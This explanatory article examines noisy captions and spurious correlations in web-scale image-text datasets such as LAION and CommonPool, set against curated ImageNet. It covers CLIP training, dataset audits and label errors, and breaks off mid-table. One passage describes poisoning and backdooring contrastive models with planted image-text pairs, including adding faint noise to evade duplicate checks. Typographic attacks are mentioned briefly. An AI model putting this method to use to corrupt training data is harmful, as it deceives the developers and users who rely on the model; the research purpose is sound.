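# Spurious correlations and noisy captions in web-scale image-text data as security weaknesses, compared with curated image datasets

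## How image-text models are trained, and on what data

Image-text models are neural networks that learn to relate images to language from images paired with text. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers use CLIP and its successors to classify and search images, filter other datasets and guide image generators. Training requires hundreds of millions or billions of examples, too many to caption by hand, so developers take the text from the web. Most of it is alt-text, the text in a web page's code that stands in for an image when it cannot load or when a blind reader's software reads the page aloud.

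Earlier image classifiers learned from curated labelled datasets. For the standard one, ImageNet, people checked more than a million photographs against fixed categories. Those classifiers are unimodal, meaning they take only images as input. Web text is cheaper than labelling and covers far more of the visual world, but it raises two security concerns. Words and images often appear together on web pages for reasons unrelated to what the image shows, so a model can learn a false association that an attacker later exploits. An attacker can also plant an association, since anyone can publish a web page. Curated datasets contain false associations too, so it takes care to work out how much of the problem comes from captions.

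### What one pair asks a model to learn

If an online shop gives a photograph of a bicycle the alt-text "BK-2041-R", a crawler can store the two together as an image-text pair, which is one training example, even though the text doesn't mention a bicycle. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe similar real cases in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. Some photographs in an older Flickr collection have file names such as 20160716_113957.JPG as their "titles". Jia, Yang and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, give "1920x1080" and "alt_img" as examples of alt-texts that recur across many unrelated images.

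CLIP processes an image-text pair with two networks. The image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns the text into an embedding with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both embeddings to length one, so their inner product equals their cosine similarity, which is higher when they point in closer directions. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. They switched to the easier task of matching the images in a batch with their texts. This method, called contrastive pretraining, pulls the embeddings of paired images and texts together and pushes unpaired ones apart.

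Take a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of the $i$-th image and $y_j$ the embedding of the $j$-th text, so that $x_i$ and $y_i$ belong to the same pair. Let $\sigma$ be the temperature, a positive number that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, which is the inner product of $x_i$ and $y_j$. The image-to-text half of the loss, which Jia and colleagues set out in an equivalent form, is

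$$L_{i2t} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\sigma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\sigma}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives to image $i$'s own text, out of all $N$ texts in the batch. The other half of the loss, $L_{t2i}$, uses the probability the model gives to each text's own image, out of all $N$ images. CLIP averages the two halves. It uses batches of 32,768 pairs and learns $\sigma$ along with the model's other parameters.

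A batch of three is enough to show what a mismatch does. Let the temperature be 0.1, and let a half-trained model give a cosine similarity of 0.3 where a text fits an image and 0.1 where it does not. Dividing by the temperature gives these scores:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a bicycle against a wall" | "BK-2041-R" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Photo of one bicycle | 1 | 3 | 1 |
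| Photo of another bicycle | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. The dog's own text gets probability $e^3/(e^3+e+e) \approx 0.79$, for a loss of 0.24, and the first bicycle has the same loss. The second bicycle's own text is the product code, which gets $e/(e^3+e+e) \approx 0.11$, for a loss of 2.24. The average is 0.91, and the mismatched pair accounts for 82% of it. In the text-to-image half, the three losses are 0.24, 0.76 and 1.10, averaging 0.70. The loss for "a bicycle against a wall" is 0.76 because the caption fits two photographs equally well and only one of them counts as correct. The full loss is the mean of the two halves, about 0.80.

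Training changes the encoders to reduce that number. Each image is pulled towards its own text in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave that text, and pushed away from every other text in proportion to the probability the model gave that one. So the second bicycle moves towards "BK-2041-R" with weight 0.89 and away from "a bicycle against a wall" with weight 0.79, while the dog moves towards its caption with weight 0.21. The second bicycle has the highest loss in the batch even though the model had recognised it. One such step does little harm, since many other bicycle photographs push the encoders the other way. Lasting damage depends on whether the bad pairs push them in the same direction.

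After pretraining, the model can be used to classify images. To sort photographs into dogs, cats and bicycles, a user writes a description of each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", embeds the descriptions and the photograph, and picks the class whose description lies closest to the photograph. This is called zero-shot classification because the model labels the image with no training on the task. Wording matters somewhat, because a bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine). Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet from the "A photo of a" template and another 3.5 from averaging over 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. This matters for security because the class descriptions get their meaning from web text, so an association in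 the captions can affect the classifier's answer with no later round of labelled training in between.

### How the datasets came together

The early web datasets were strictly filtered. To build Conceptual Captions, Google started with over 5 billion candidate images from about a billion English web pages and kept 3.3 million, rejecting 99.94% (Sharma and Soricut, 2018, *Conceptual Captions*). Google AI's *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes the steps. Checks on size, shape and adult content removed more than 65% of the candidates. Text rules, aimed at hashtags and search-engine keywords among other things, let through only 3% of what remained. The next step kept only pairs in which an image classifier detected something the text also mentioned, which removed about 60% of those left. Finally, the software replaced names with general concepts, so that "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra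 on the red carpet" became "actor on the red carpet". Raters judged about 90% of the results accurate. In *Conceptual 12M*, Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) loosened the image and text rules to get 12.4 million pairs, accepting that a smaller share of the captions would fit their images well.

To build CLIP's training set, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compiled 500,000 queries, mostly words and phrases from English Wikipedia, and searched public internet sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of them. They kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate. The final dataset had 400 million pairs, and OpenAI never released it.

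Google's ALIGN went furthest in reducing filtering. Jia and colleagues dropped most of the Conceptual Captions cleaning and kept simple rules that excluded alt-text if it was shared by more than ten images, contained very rare words, or was shorter than three words or longer than twenty. They did not test whether text and image matched. Their model, trained on 1.8 billion pairs, reached 76.4% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, level with CLIP, and they concluded that "the scale of our corpus can make up for its noise". Much of the later work starts from that claim. The result shows that a very noisy dataset can produce a very good model, but not that the noise is harmless. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) later found that applying their best filter to a pool of 12.8 billion pairs gave a model 6.9 points more accurate on ImageNet than training on the whole pool with the same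 amount of compute.

LAION, a non-profit group, built open datasets to replace the ones that companies kept private. It took images with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and filtered the pairs using OpenAI's released CLIP model. The similarity that a trained CLIP model assigns to an image and a text is the pair's CLIP score. For the first dataset, *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped every pair scoring below 0.3, a threshold they picked by looking at examples. For the larger *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) set the cut-off at 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages, which removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion. In the batch of three above, the two photographs with descriptions would pass, and the pair with the product code, which scored 0.1, would fail.

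The cut-off removes a lot of junk, but it also means that later models train only on pairs that CLIP scores highly. If CLIP already links an image to a text for a bad reason, the pair passes. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that this filter ties OpenCLIP, the open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION's data, closely to the original. LAION later withdrew some material. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse images led to a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs.

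CommonPool, DataComp's pool of image-text pairs, leaves out the matching test so that researchers can compare filters. Gadre and colleagues extracted about 88 billion pairs of image addresses and alt-texts from Common Crawl, tried to download 40 billion, and obtained 16.8 billion. They removed sexual and other unsafe content and near-copies of common test images, then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random. Like LAION, they publish web addresses and leave the downloading to users. They also publish a digital fingerprint of each image, so that users can detect when the file at an address has changed.

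ImageNet's builders also used the web, but only to find candidate images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that they took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. For each category, they queried several image search engines in several languages and paid crowd workers to check the results. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), each worker saw a grid of candidates and a description of one category, and selected the images that contained it. Several workers voted on each image, and the builders kept only those with a convincing majority. The widely used version has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories, and a check of 1,500 test images found five errors. However, the workers were confirming or rejecting a proposed label, which is easier than choosing the best label from a thousand.

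### What "noise" covers

ALIGN's claim about noise depends on the kind of noise. One kind is random mismatch. Suppose a fifth of all bicycle photographs have useless captions, every one different. Each caption pulls its image in a different direction, but "bicycle" is still the text that bicycle photographs have in common. More data helps against this kind of noise because unrelated errors average out.

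If the same fifth all carry the words "free shipping", the model will learn to associate those words with bicycles, and ten times as much data will only strengthen the association. Such systematic association can arise even when every caption is true. For example, if most photographs captioned "cow" show a cow on grass, the model will associate grass with the word. A spurious correlation is a feature that accompanies a label in the training data without making the label true, and it becomes a shortcut once a model relies on it. The correlation between cows and grass can occur just as easily in a labelled dataset without captions, but parrot captions, which repeat words printed in the image, are peculiar to image-text data. A model can match such a caption to its image by reading the printed words, without recognising anything else in the picture.

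The remaining case is a pair that an adversary has planted. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) add copies of one image to the training data, each with a different caption containing a false label such as "basketball". Any one of these pairs looks like an ordinary bad caption. Together they train the model to associate the image with the false label, and hardly any legitimate pair counteracts this, which is why a handful among millions could be enough in their tests. Carlini and Terzis add that developers use automatic cleaning, such as removing duplicates, to reduce obvious label noise, and that it was never designed for security. An attacker can get past a duplicate check by adding faint random noise to each copy.

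The ALIGN result therefore supports a claim about random mismatch between images and captions. Benchmark averages provide little evidence about systematic associations, which may also hold in the test images, and no evidence about planted image-text pairs, because the experiment didn't include any.

### Separating curation from captions

A model trained on ImageNet and one trained on LAION differ in many respects, so the difference in their performance can't be put down to captions alone. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) list five differences for CLIP: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. To isolate the effect of language, they built ImageNet-Captions, which combines 463,622 curated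 ImageNet photographs with the uncurated titles, descriptions and tags they originally had on Flickr. By contrast, *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trains image-only models on the pictures from MetaCLIP, a public reconstruction of CLIP's dataset, and ignores the captions.

| | No captions in training | Captions in training |
|---|---|---|
| Images checked by people | ImageNet | ImageNet-Captions |
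| Images taken from the web without such checks | MetaCLIP images alone | LAION, ALIGN |

Datasets in the same row of the table differ in their captions, and those in the same column differ in their curation. ImageNet and LAION differ in both, so comparing them mixes the two effects. Comparisons also need to control for size separately, because the datasets in the bottom row are hundreds or thousands of times larger than those in the top row.

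Curation can narrow the variety of images as well as remove errors. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) rebuilt ImageNet from LAION by searching only the captions, and got 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 categories. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new set, while CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2%. The new images were also more varied in almost two-thirds of the categories. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to how the images were selected. Workers who see a photograph can favour typical views, which narrows the range of images. A caption search can select only on what the caption mentions, so lighting, angle and background stay closer to how they occur on the web. The comparison is imperfect because LAION's images had already passed a CLIP filter, which uses the image as well as the caption. Still, this is a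 reason why curated data could leave a model more dependent on typical backgrounds, even when nearly every label is correct.

### Two ways to measure robustness

Accuracy on shifted data, meaning images collected differently from the standard test set, tends to rise with ordinary accuracy. A better model therefore looks more robust even if nothing about its robustness has changed. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, correct for this with effective robustness:

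$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ predicts the shifted accuracy from the standard accuracy, and Taori and colleagues estimate it by fitting a trend to 78 ordinary ImageNet models. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If the trend predicts 68% for the first and 80% for the second, the first has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4, although the second is more accurate on both test sets.

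Worst-group accuracy can reveal failures that an average hides. It is a model's lowest accuracy on any group of test images, with the images grouped by label and spurious feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. The smallest of its four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A standard model scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. If a group makes up 1.2% of the test images, getting 40% of it wrong lowers the average by less than half a point.

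Worst-group accuracy is more relevant to attacks, since an attacker can always choose images from the worst group, such as waterbirds on land. But the groups can't be formed until someone identifies the spurious feature, and nobody has a full list of candidates for billions of web captions. Effective robustness doesn't require such a list, but it averages over images that weren't chosen to fool the model, so a model can score high and still rely on a shortcut that fails whenever an attacker exploits it.

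## What audits of the datasets have found

Inspecting the training data is one way to find candidate spurious features. Auditors can't read billions of image-text pairs, so they run software over the dataset and check a few hundred by hand. Much of this work covers LAION's datasets, because LAION publishes its lists of pairs. ImageNet is small enough for people to relabel its entire validation set, the 50,000 images on which researchers usually test classifiers.

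### Captions that repeat printed words

For *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues searched for parrot captions in 1.99 billion pairs from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They ran a text-spotting model called DeepSolo, which finds printed words in an image and transcribes them, and compared the transcript with the caption. Let $C$ be the set of distinct words in the caption and $O$ the set of distinct words that DeepSolo read in the image. The overlap rate is

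$$r = \frac{|C \cap O|}{|C|}$$

Lin and colleagues count a caption as a parrot caption if any of its words appear in the image. They measure the overlap as the share of the caption's distinct words that appear there. For the caption "Denver Broncos Carbon Small Over Small Metal Acrylic Cut License Plate Frame" in the dataset, the rate is 18%, because the image contains "Denver Broncos", two of the caption's 11 distinct words. For "Wine Sense: The Art of Appreciating Wine by Steve Shipley", the rate is 100%, because the image contains every word.

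By that definition, 663.6 million images have parrot captions, which is a third of all the images and 61% of those with printed text. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 90%, which its own counts don't support. Typical examples are posters, book covers, advertisements and presentation slides. Most parrot captions share only a few words with the text in the image, but many repeat that text almost completely.

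These rates could be too low or too high. DeepSolo misreads some words and performs poorly on images that contain more than a hundred words, which make up about 2% of the dataset. Counting near-matches in spelling raises the average overlap rate across the dataset from 15.4% to 30.5%. But the method also counts common words such as "the", so a long caption and a page of print can overlap by chance.

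To measure how much the printed words contribute to the CLIP score, Lin and colleagues painted over them, filling each patch from the pixels around it. Because painting could lower the score just by damaging the picture, they also ran a control in which they painted over patches at the positions where text appeared in other images. They scored every version with OpenAI's released CLIP.

| Images from LAION-2B | Mean CLIP score |
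|---|---|
| No printed text | 0.322 |
| Printed text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Printed text, random patches painted over | 0.326 |
| Printed text, all of it painted over | 0.297 |

Painting over part of an image lowers its CLIP score by 0.010 by itself, and removing the words lowers it by a further 0.029. The average image with text scores 0.056 above LAION's cut-off of 0.28 for English pairs, so the words account for about half of that margin. Painting over only the words that also appear in the caption has almost the same effect, with a score of 0.299 compared with 0.334 for its control. Some images score higher without their text. For example, the name "EMILY" on a bag interferes with CLIP's recognition of the bag.

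Google built CC12M, the dataset described in *Conceptual 12M*, without a CLIP filter, so it makes a useful comparison.

| | LAION-2B | CC12M |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 1.99 billion | 9.2 million |
| Images with printed text | 54.6% | 37.1% |
| Average overlap rate, all images | 15.4% | 6.2% |
| Average overlap rate, images with printed text | 28.2% | 15.9% |

Painting over all the text in CC12M lowers the dataset's mean CLIP score from 0.302 to 0.291. Only 37% of the images contain text, so the average drop for those images is about 0.029, compared with 0.038 in LAION-2B. Printed words therefore raise the CLIP score in both datasets, but LAION-2B has more of them and its captions repeat them more often. This is what one would expect if LAION's filter favours parrot captions, but it isn't proof, because CC12M went through filtering rules that LAION-2B didn't, and Lin and colleagues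 did not measure a single pool of pairs before and after CLIP filtering.

### Captions that don't fit the image

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted image-text pairs whose caption and image seem unrelated. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly object names, from 27 standard test datasets. For each pair, they listed the concepts named in the caption and used an image-tagging model to list those visible in the image. They called a pair misaligned if the two lists had no concepts in common. They then judged 200 random pairs from each of four datasets by hand.

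| Dataset | Source of the text | Misaligned, by software | Misaligned, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Alt-text, CLIP filter | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| CC3M (Conceptual Captions) | Alt-text, strict rules | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC12M | Alt-text, looser rules | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | Flickr users' own text | 36.5% | 40.5% |

The hand check supports the ranking, but 7% of 200 is only 14 pairs, so the margin of error is almost four points either way. Udandarao and colleagues attribute YFCC-15M's high rate to missing text filters, since Flickr users often write about the occasion rather than what the photograph shows. The CLIP filter is the most obvious reason for LAION-400M's low rate, but it can't be the only one, because LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of LAION images chosen for their looks, had a rate of 14.3%.

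LAION's data have few irrelevant captions but many parrot captions, which repeat text shown in the image. Filtering by CLIP score could produce both. Such a filter rejects a picture of a bicycle captioned with a product code but keeps a book cover captioned with its title. The book cover and its caption also pass the misalignment test if the caption names anything visible.

The test is also lenient because it requires only one shared concept. A photograph of a man on a horse would pass with the caption "man of the year". It can be too strict as well, because a caption that correctly names something outside the 4,029 concepts may fail. More importantly for security, the test counts a million unrelated mismatches the same as a million copies of one mismatch, although only the repeated mismatch would lead a model to learn a false association.

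Newer datasets often add or substitute captions written by a model, which typically have a different defect in that they include details the image doesn't confirm. For *MONET* (2026), a large dataset for training image generators, annotators compared pairs of captions for 5,000 images. They ranked the long captions from two recent models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and InternVL3-8B, above the original web text, although their instructions warned that longer captions may sound detailed and still include invented content. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) checked individual claims in rewritten captions for CC12M images. Seven volunteers found that the image supported 78% of the claims from the paper's own captions and 70% of those from LLaVA-NeXT, a public vision-language model. They marked most of the remaining claims as uncertain and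 rejected hardly any. With only 111 and 47 judgments, the gap between the two could be chance. A rewritten caption makes several claims about the picture, and a person looking at the image can't confirm roughly a quarter of them. This problem doesn't arise with an alt-text like "BK-2041-R", which makes no claim about the picture.

### Associations in captions that may be accurate

Checking that captions fit their images can't reveal whether certain words appear disproportionately with certain kinds of images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of skew in how the dataset presents people. They used a detector to locate people in the images and three vision-language models to label a sample of them by perceived gender and ethnicity. They then trained classifiers mainly on the cases where all three models agreed, and used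 the classifiers to label 200 million detected people in 107.5 million images.

They next collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the dataset. Men's share of the crime-related images was 57% higher than their share of the dataset. The share was 51% higher for people perceived as Black, 206% higher for those perceived as Middle Eastern, and 22% lower for both those perceived as White and those perceived as East Asian. The classifier's ethnicity labels are uncertain, but not much more so than human judgment. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier agreed with people at 0.64, and people agreed with each other at 0.65.

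Many of these captions may be accurate, for instance when a news photograph shows a defendant in court, so a filter that tests whether text and image match would keep them. The association comes from what publishers choose to photograph and write about, so collecting more web pages of the same kind would not remove it.

Watermarks are another pattern that can occur alongside an accurate caption. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied them in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* because they signal that an owner objects to copying. They checked random samples by hand and found watermarks on 106 of 955 CommonPool images (11%) and 176 of 1,308 LAION-5B images (13%). They also tested automatic detectors. One had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 97% on a standard watermark test but 47% on the CommonPool sample. Detectors tended to report a watermark in any image that contained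 text. LAION-5B includes a watermark score for each image, but only 34% of the images flagged by this score at the usual threshold have a watermark. Audits that rely on software alone may therefore be unreliable, because tools that work on a tidy benchmark can fail on ordinary web images.

### Label errors in ImageNet

Audits of ImageNet's validation set have found error rates far above the 0.3% its builders found in their own check, largely because the audits used a harder test than whether one proposed label fits. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) points out that a label can look reasonable on its own but wrong beside the alternatives. For example, ImageNet's workers had accepted "quill" for a picture of a feather boa.

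Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a model to choose which labels people should recheck. The model gave each image a probability for every class. They used these probabilities to estimate how often images of one class carry another class's label, and therefore how many labels were wrong. They flagged that many images, starting with those where the given label's probability was furthest below that of the most likely other class.

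The model flagged 5,440 images as possibly mislabeled, and five crowd workers reviewed each one. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it as the single right answer. By this criterion, 2,916 images were mislabeled, or 5.8% of the validation set. Workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 of these, or 2.9% of the set. They thought both the original and the suggested label applied in 597 cases and neither in 293, and they reached no majority in 598. The total is a lower bound, because nobody checked the images that the model didn't flag.

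Beyer and colleagues looked mainly at ImageNet images that have several valid labels. They collected label suggestions from six models and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. People judged the remaining 24,889 images, with up to eight candidate labels shown at once. About 29% of these images had several objects or fell into a category that ImageNet lists twice, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

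The most thorough audit so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). They trained seven annotators, who redefined classes where necessary and drew a box around each prominent object, aided by model suggestions. The researchers judge about 12% of the original ImageNet labels wrong. Of the mislabeled images, 2,763 show a single different class, 1,387 show several classes that don't include the original label, and 1,886 show no object from any ImageNet class.

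Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the images in their audit have more than one valid label, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier audits. They attribute the gap to their initial rule, which asked annotators to label every visible object, so the higher figure partly reflects how thoroughly people looked. The share of wrong labels is probably more reliable, although many of the hardest cases involve wildlife, and the annotators weren't wildlife experts.

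Most of these wrong labels still name something related to the image, unlike a product code used as a caption. In one example from Volkov and colleagues, a sidewinder is labeled "Saharan horned viper", a different snake that looks almost the same. Northcutt and colleagues likewise conclude that ImageNet's errors are mostly systematic confusions. Models can learn such errors, and in the group's tests, higher-capacity models reproduced the wrong labels more often than small ones.

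These findings concern the validation set. Models learn from the training set, which nobody has fully relabelled by hand, so the best evidence about its labels is indirect. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the 2020 project by Beyer and colleagues also compared the training labels with the predictions of models that hadn't trained on those images, and about 90% were consistent. The other 10% includes both label errors and model errors.

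Label errors also affect robustness measurements, because many shifted test sets reuse ImageNet's classes. Volkov and colleagues took images on which two strong, dissimilar models agreed and counted how often the label contradicted both. The label did so for 14.8% of such images in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, compared with 2.6% for the same classes in the relabelled ImageNet. They estimate that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels are wrong, so models lose some accuracy on that test for correct answers.

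### False cues in ImageNet

Correct labels don't prevent false associations. The best-known case is the class "carton". According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), training images in this class and several others have Chinese watermarks, generally across the centre. Carton images often also have a domain name or timestamp in the bottom right corner. The pictures do show cartons, so a worker who confirmed the label was right.

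Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested whether classifiers had picked this up. They stamped 998 ImageNet images with random seven-character strings of Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits, and measured how well each class output of 20 ImageNet-trained networks separated the stamped images from the clean ones. Chinese characters produced a much stronger response than the other three kinds, and from classes that have nothing to do with writing, including "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". For the other kinds, the most responsive classes were ones that naturally involve writing, such as "web site" and "book jacket". In one network, GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class outputs were sensitive to the Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues also cite another group's finding that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to the validation images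 lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6%.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) extends the search to all of ImageNet and lists 322 harmful spurious features. It counts a feature as harmful if classifiers consistently report an object in real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. For instance, they report a fireboat when they see a jet of water. The features were found by inspecting one classifier but also misled other leading ones, which suggests that they stem from the training images rather than a quirk of one model. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k reduced the dependence on these features, but classes such as "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

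### Comparing the defects

The audits measure different things, so the rates in each row below are only loosely comparable.

| Defect | Web image-text data | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text or label doesn't fit the image | 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset | About 12% of validation labels |
| Printed words give away the text or label | A third of LAION-2B images share a word with their caption | 284 of 31,448 single-label images require reading |
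| Watermarks | 11% of CommonPool, 13% of LAION-5B | No overall count, but common in "carton" |
| Features that go with a label | Crime words and perceived ethnicity, among others | 322 documented features |

In the first row, ImageNet is no cleaner than LAION-400M, which is surprising for a dataset checked by hand, but the two figures use different standards. An ImageNet label must be the right class out of a thousand, including about 118 dog breeds, while a LAION caption passes if it mentions anything in the picture. The sidewinder labelled as a viper would probably pass by the LAION standard, since both are snakes.

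The second row shows that training on ImageNet seldom rewards a model for reading text in images, while training on LAION-2B often does. This is because LAION-2B's captions can repeat the words printed on a particular mug or poster, unlike ImageNet's fixed list of categories.

Watermarks show why a rate says little about danger. Bykov and colleagues started from a sample with one image per ImageNet class and had to discard just two for having Chinese watermarks already. LAION-5B has watermarks of some kind on 13% of its images. Yet the rarer pattern produced the documented shortcut, because it was concentrated in particular classes. A standard measure of concentration, which Girrbach and colleagues use in part of their audit, is pointwise mutual information. For a feature $f$ and a label $y$ it is

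$$\mathrm{PMI}(f, y) = \log\frac{P(f, y)}{P(f)\,P(y)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how often a feature and a label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, if 13% of the images in every class have a watermark, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0, so the watermark doesn't help a model predict the class. If only 0.1% of all images have a watermark but half of those are cartons, the ratio is $0.0005/(0.001 \times 0.001) = 500$, for a PMI of 6.2 with natural logarithms. The link between crime words and people perceived as Middle Eastern has a ratio of 3.06 and a PMI of 1.1.

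No audit has measured how strongly watermarks correlate with particular words across LAION or CommonPool, so it isn't known whether web data contain a counterpart to the watermark pattern in ImageNet's "carton" class. They probably do, because photo agencies and shops stamp their own marks on the subjects they specialise in. Curation didn't prevent the problem in ImageNet because workers judged whether each image showed the object, so hundreds of correctly labelled images could share a pattern and still pass.

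### From a pattern in the data to a model's behaviour

An audit can show that two things occur together in the training data, but a model may still ignore the pattern if another feature predicts the text better or other examples contradict it. Watermarks and the 322 features count as shortcuts only because researchers also tested classifiers. For parrot captions, the equivalent evidence comes from training models on subsets of LAION-2B with more or fewer such captions.

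Girrbach and colleagues went further than most audits in connecting gender bias in a dataset to bias in the models trained on it. For 2,261 words for social roles and occupations that each occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M, they calculated the proportion of women in the images captioned with the word. They also measured how much closer a CLIP model trained on that dataset places each word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A linear fit to the dataset figures explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model figures, and the fit was best when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, the figure was 64%. Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people not perceived as White.

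*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP is more accurate on combinations of objects that captions often mention together. The paper counts words in captions and assumes that the objects are in the images. It states that this assumption is difficult to validate, and the misalignment rates above make it doubtful for some datasets.

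Both results are correlations. They make it plausible that CLIP learns many of the associations in its captions, but neither involved retraining a model on rebalanced data, so they don't show what removing a given association would do. Beyer and colleagues found something similar for curated data. More than three-quarters of ImageNet's "desktop computer" images also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the valid labels would match ImageNet's choice 30% of the time, but two strong classifiers matched it 71% of the time because they had learned which of several correct labels the labelling process tended to pick.

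Whether an attacker can exploit a pattern depends on how easily they can add the feature to an image and whether that feature then affects the model's output more than the object itself does. Printed words are easy to add, and typographic attacks rely on this. A watermark is just as easy to add to an image file, but harder to add to a physical scene. The association between crime words and ethnicity is less useful to an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, but it can harm people even without an attacker.

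## What theory says about learning false associations from captions

An association in the training data becomes a security problem only if training passes it on to the model. Several theory papers have worked out when that happens, using models simple enough to solve exactly. Most of them rely on a simplified loss from Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*. Each encoder is a single matrix, $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for texts, and the loss drops the exponentials and logarithms of CLIP's real one:

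$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\big[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\big]+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert W_I^\top W_T\rVert_F^2$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the plain inner product of the embeddings of image $i$ and text $j$, $n$ is the number of pairs, and the last term keeps the matrices from growing without limit.

The solution depends only on the cross-covariance matrix of images and texts. Each entry in this matrix corresponds to one image feature and one text feature, and is the average product of the two over all training pairs after subtracting their means. To score an image against a text, the trained model multiplies every image feature by every text feature, weights each product by the matching entry, and adds up the results. So the model learns an association between an image feature and a text feature to the extent that the two vary together on average across the training pairs.

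### Random mismatches shrink and systematic ones stay

Suppose half of all photographs show a bicycle, and let $b$ be $+1$ for those and $-1$ for the rest. Let $t$ be $+1$ if the caption mentions a bicycle and $-1$ if it doesn't. In 80% of pairs the caption is right, so $bt = 1$. In the other 20% the caption comes from an unrelated page, so $bt$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal odds and averages zero. The average of $bt$ over all pairs is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$. The unrelated captions weaken the correct association by a fifth but don't create a false one.

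Let $w$ be $+1$ for captions containing "free shipping" and $-1$ for the rest, and suppose for simplicity that half of the captions also contain the phrase. If the phrase has nothing to do with bicycles, the average of $bw$ is zero apart from chance. If the phrase appears exactly when the photograph shows a bicycle in a fifth of pairs, and is unrelated to bicycles in the others, the average is 0.2. The table gives each average with its standard error.

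| Average product | 10,000 pairs | 1,000,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
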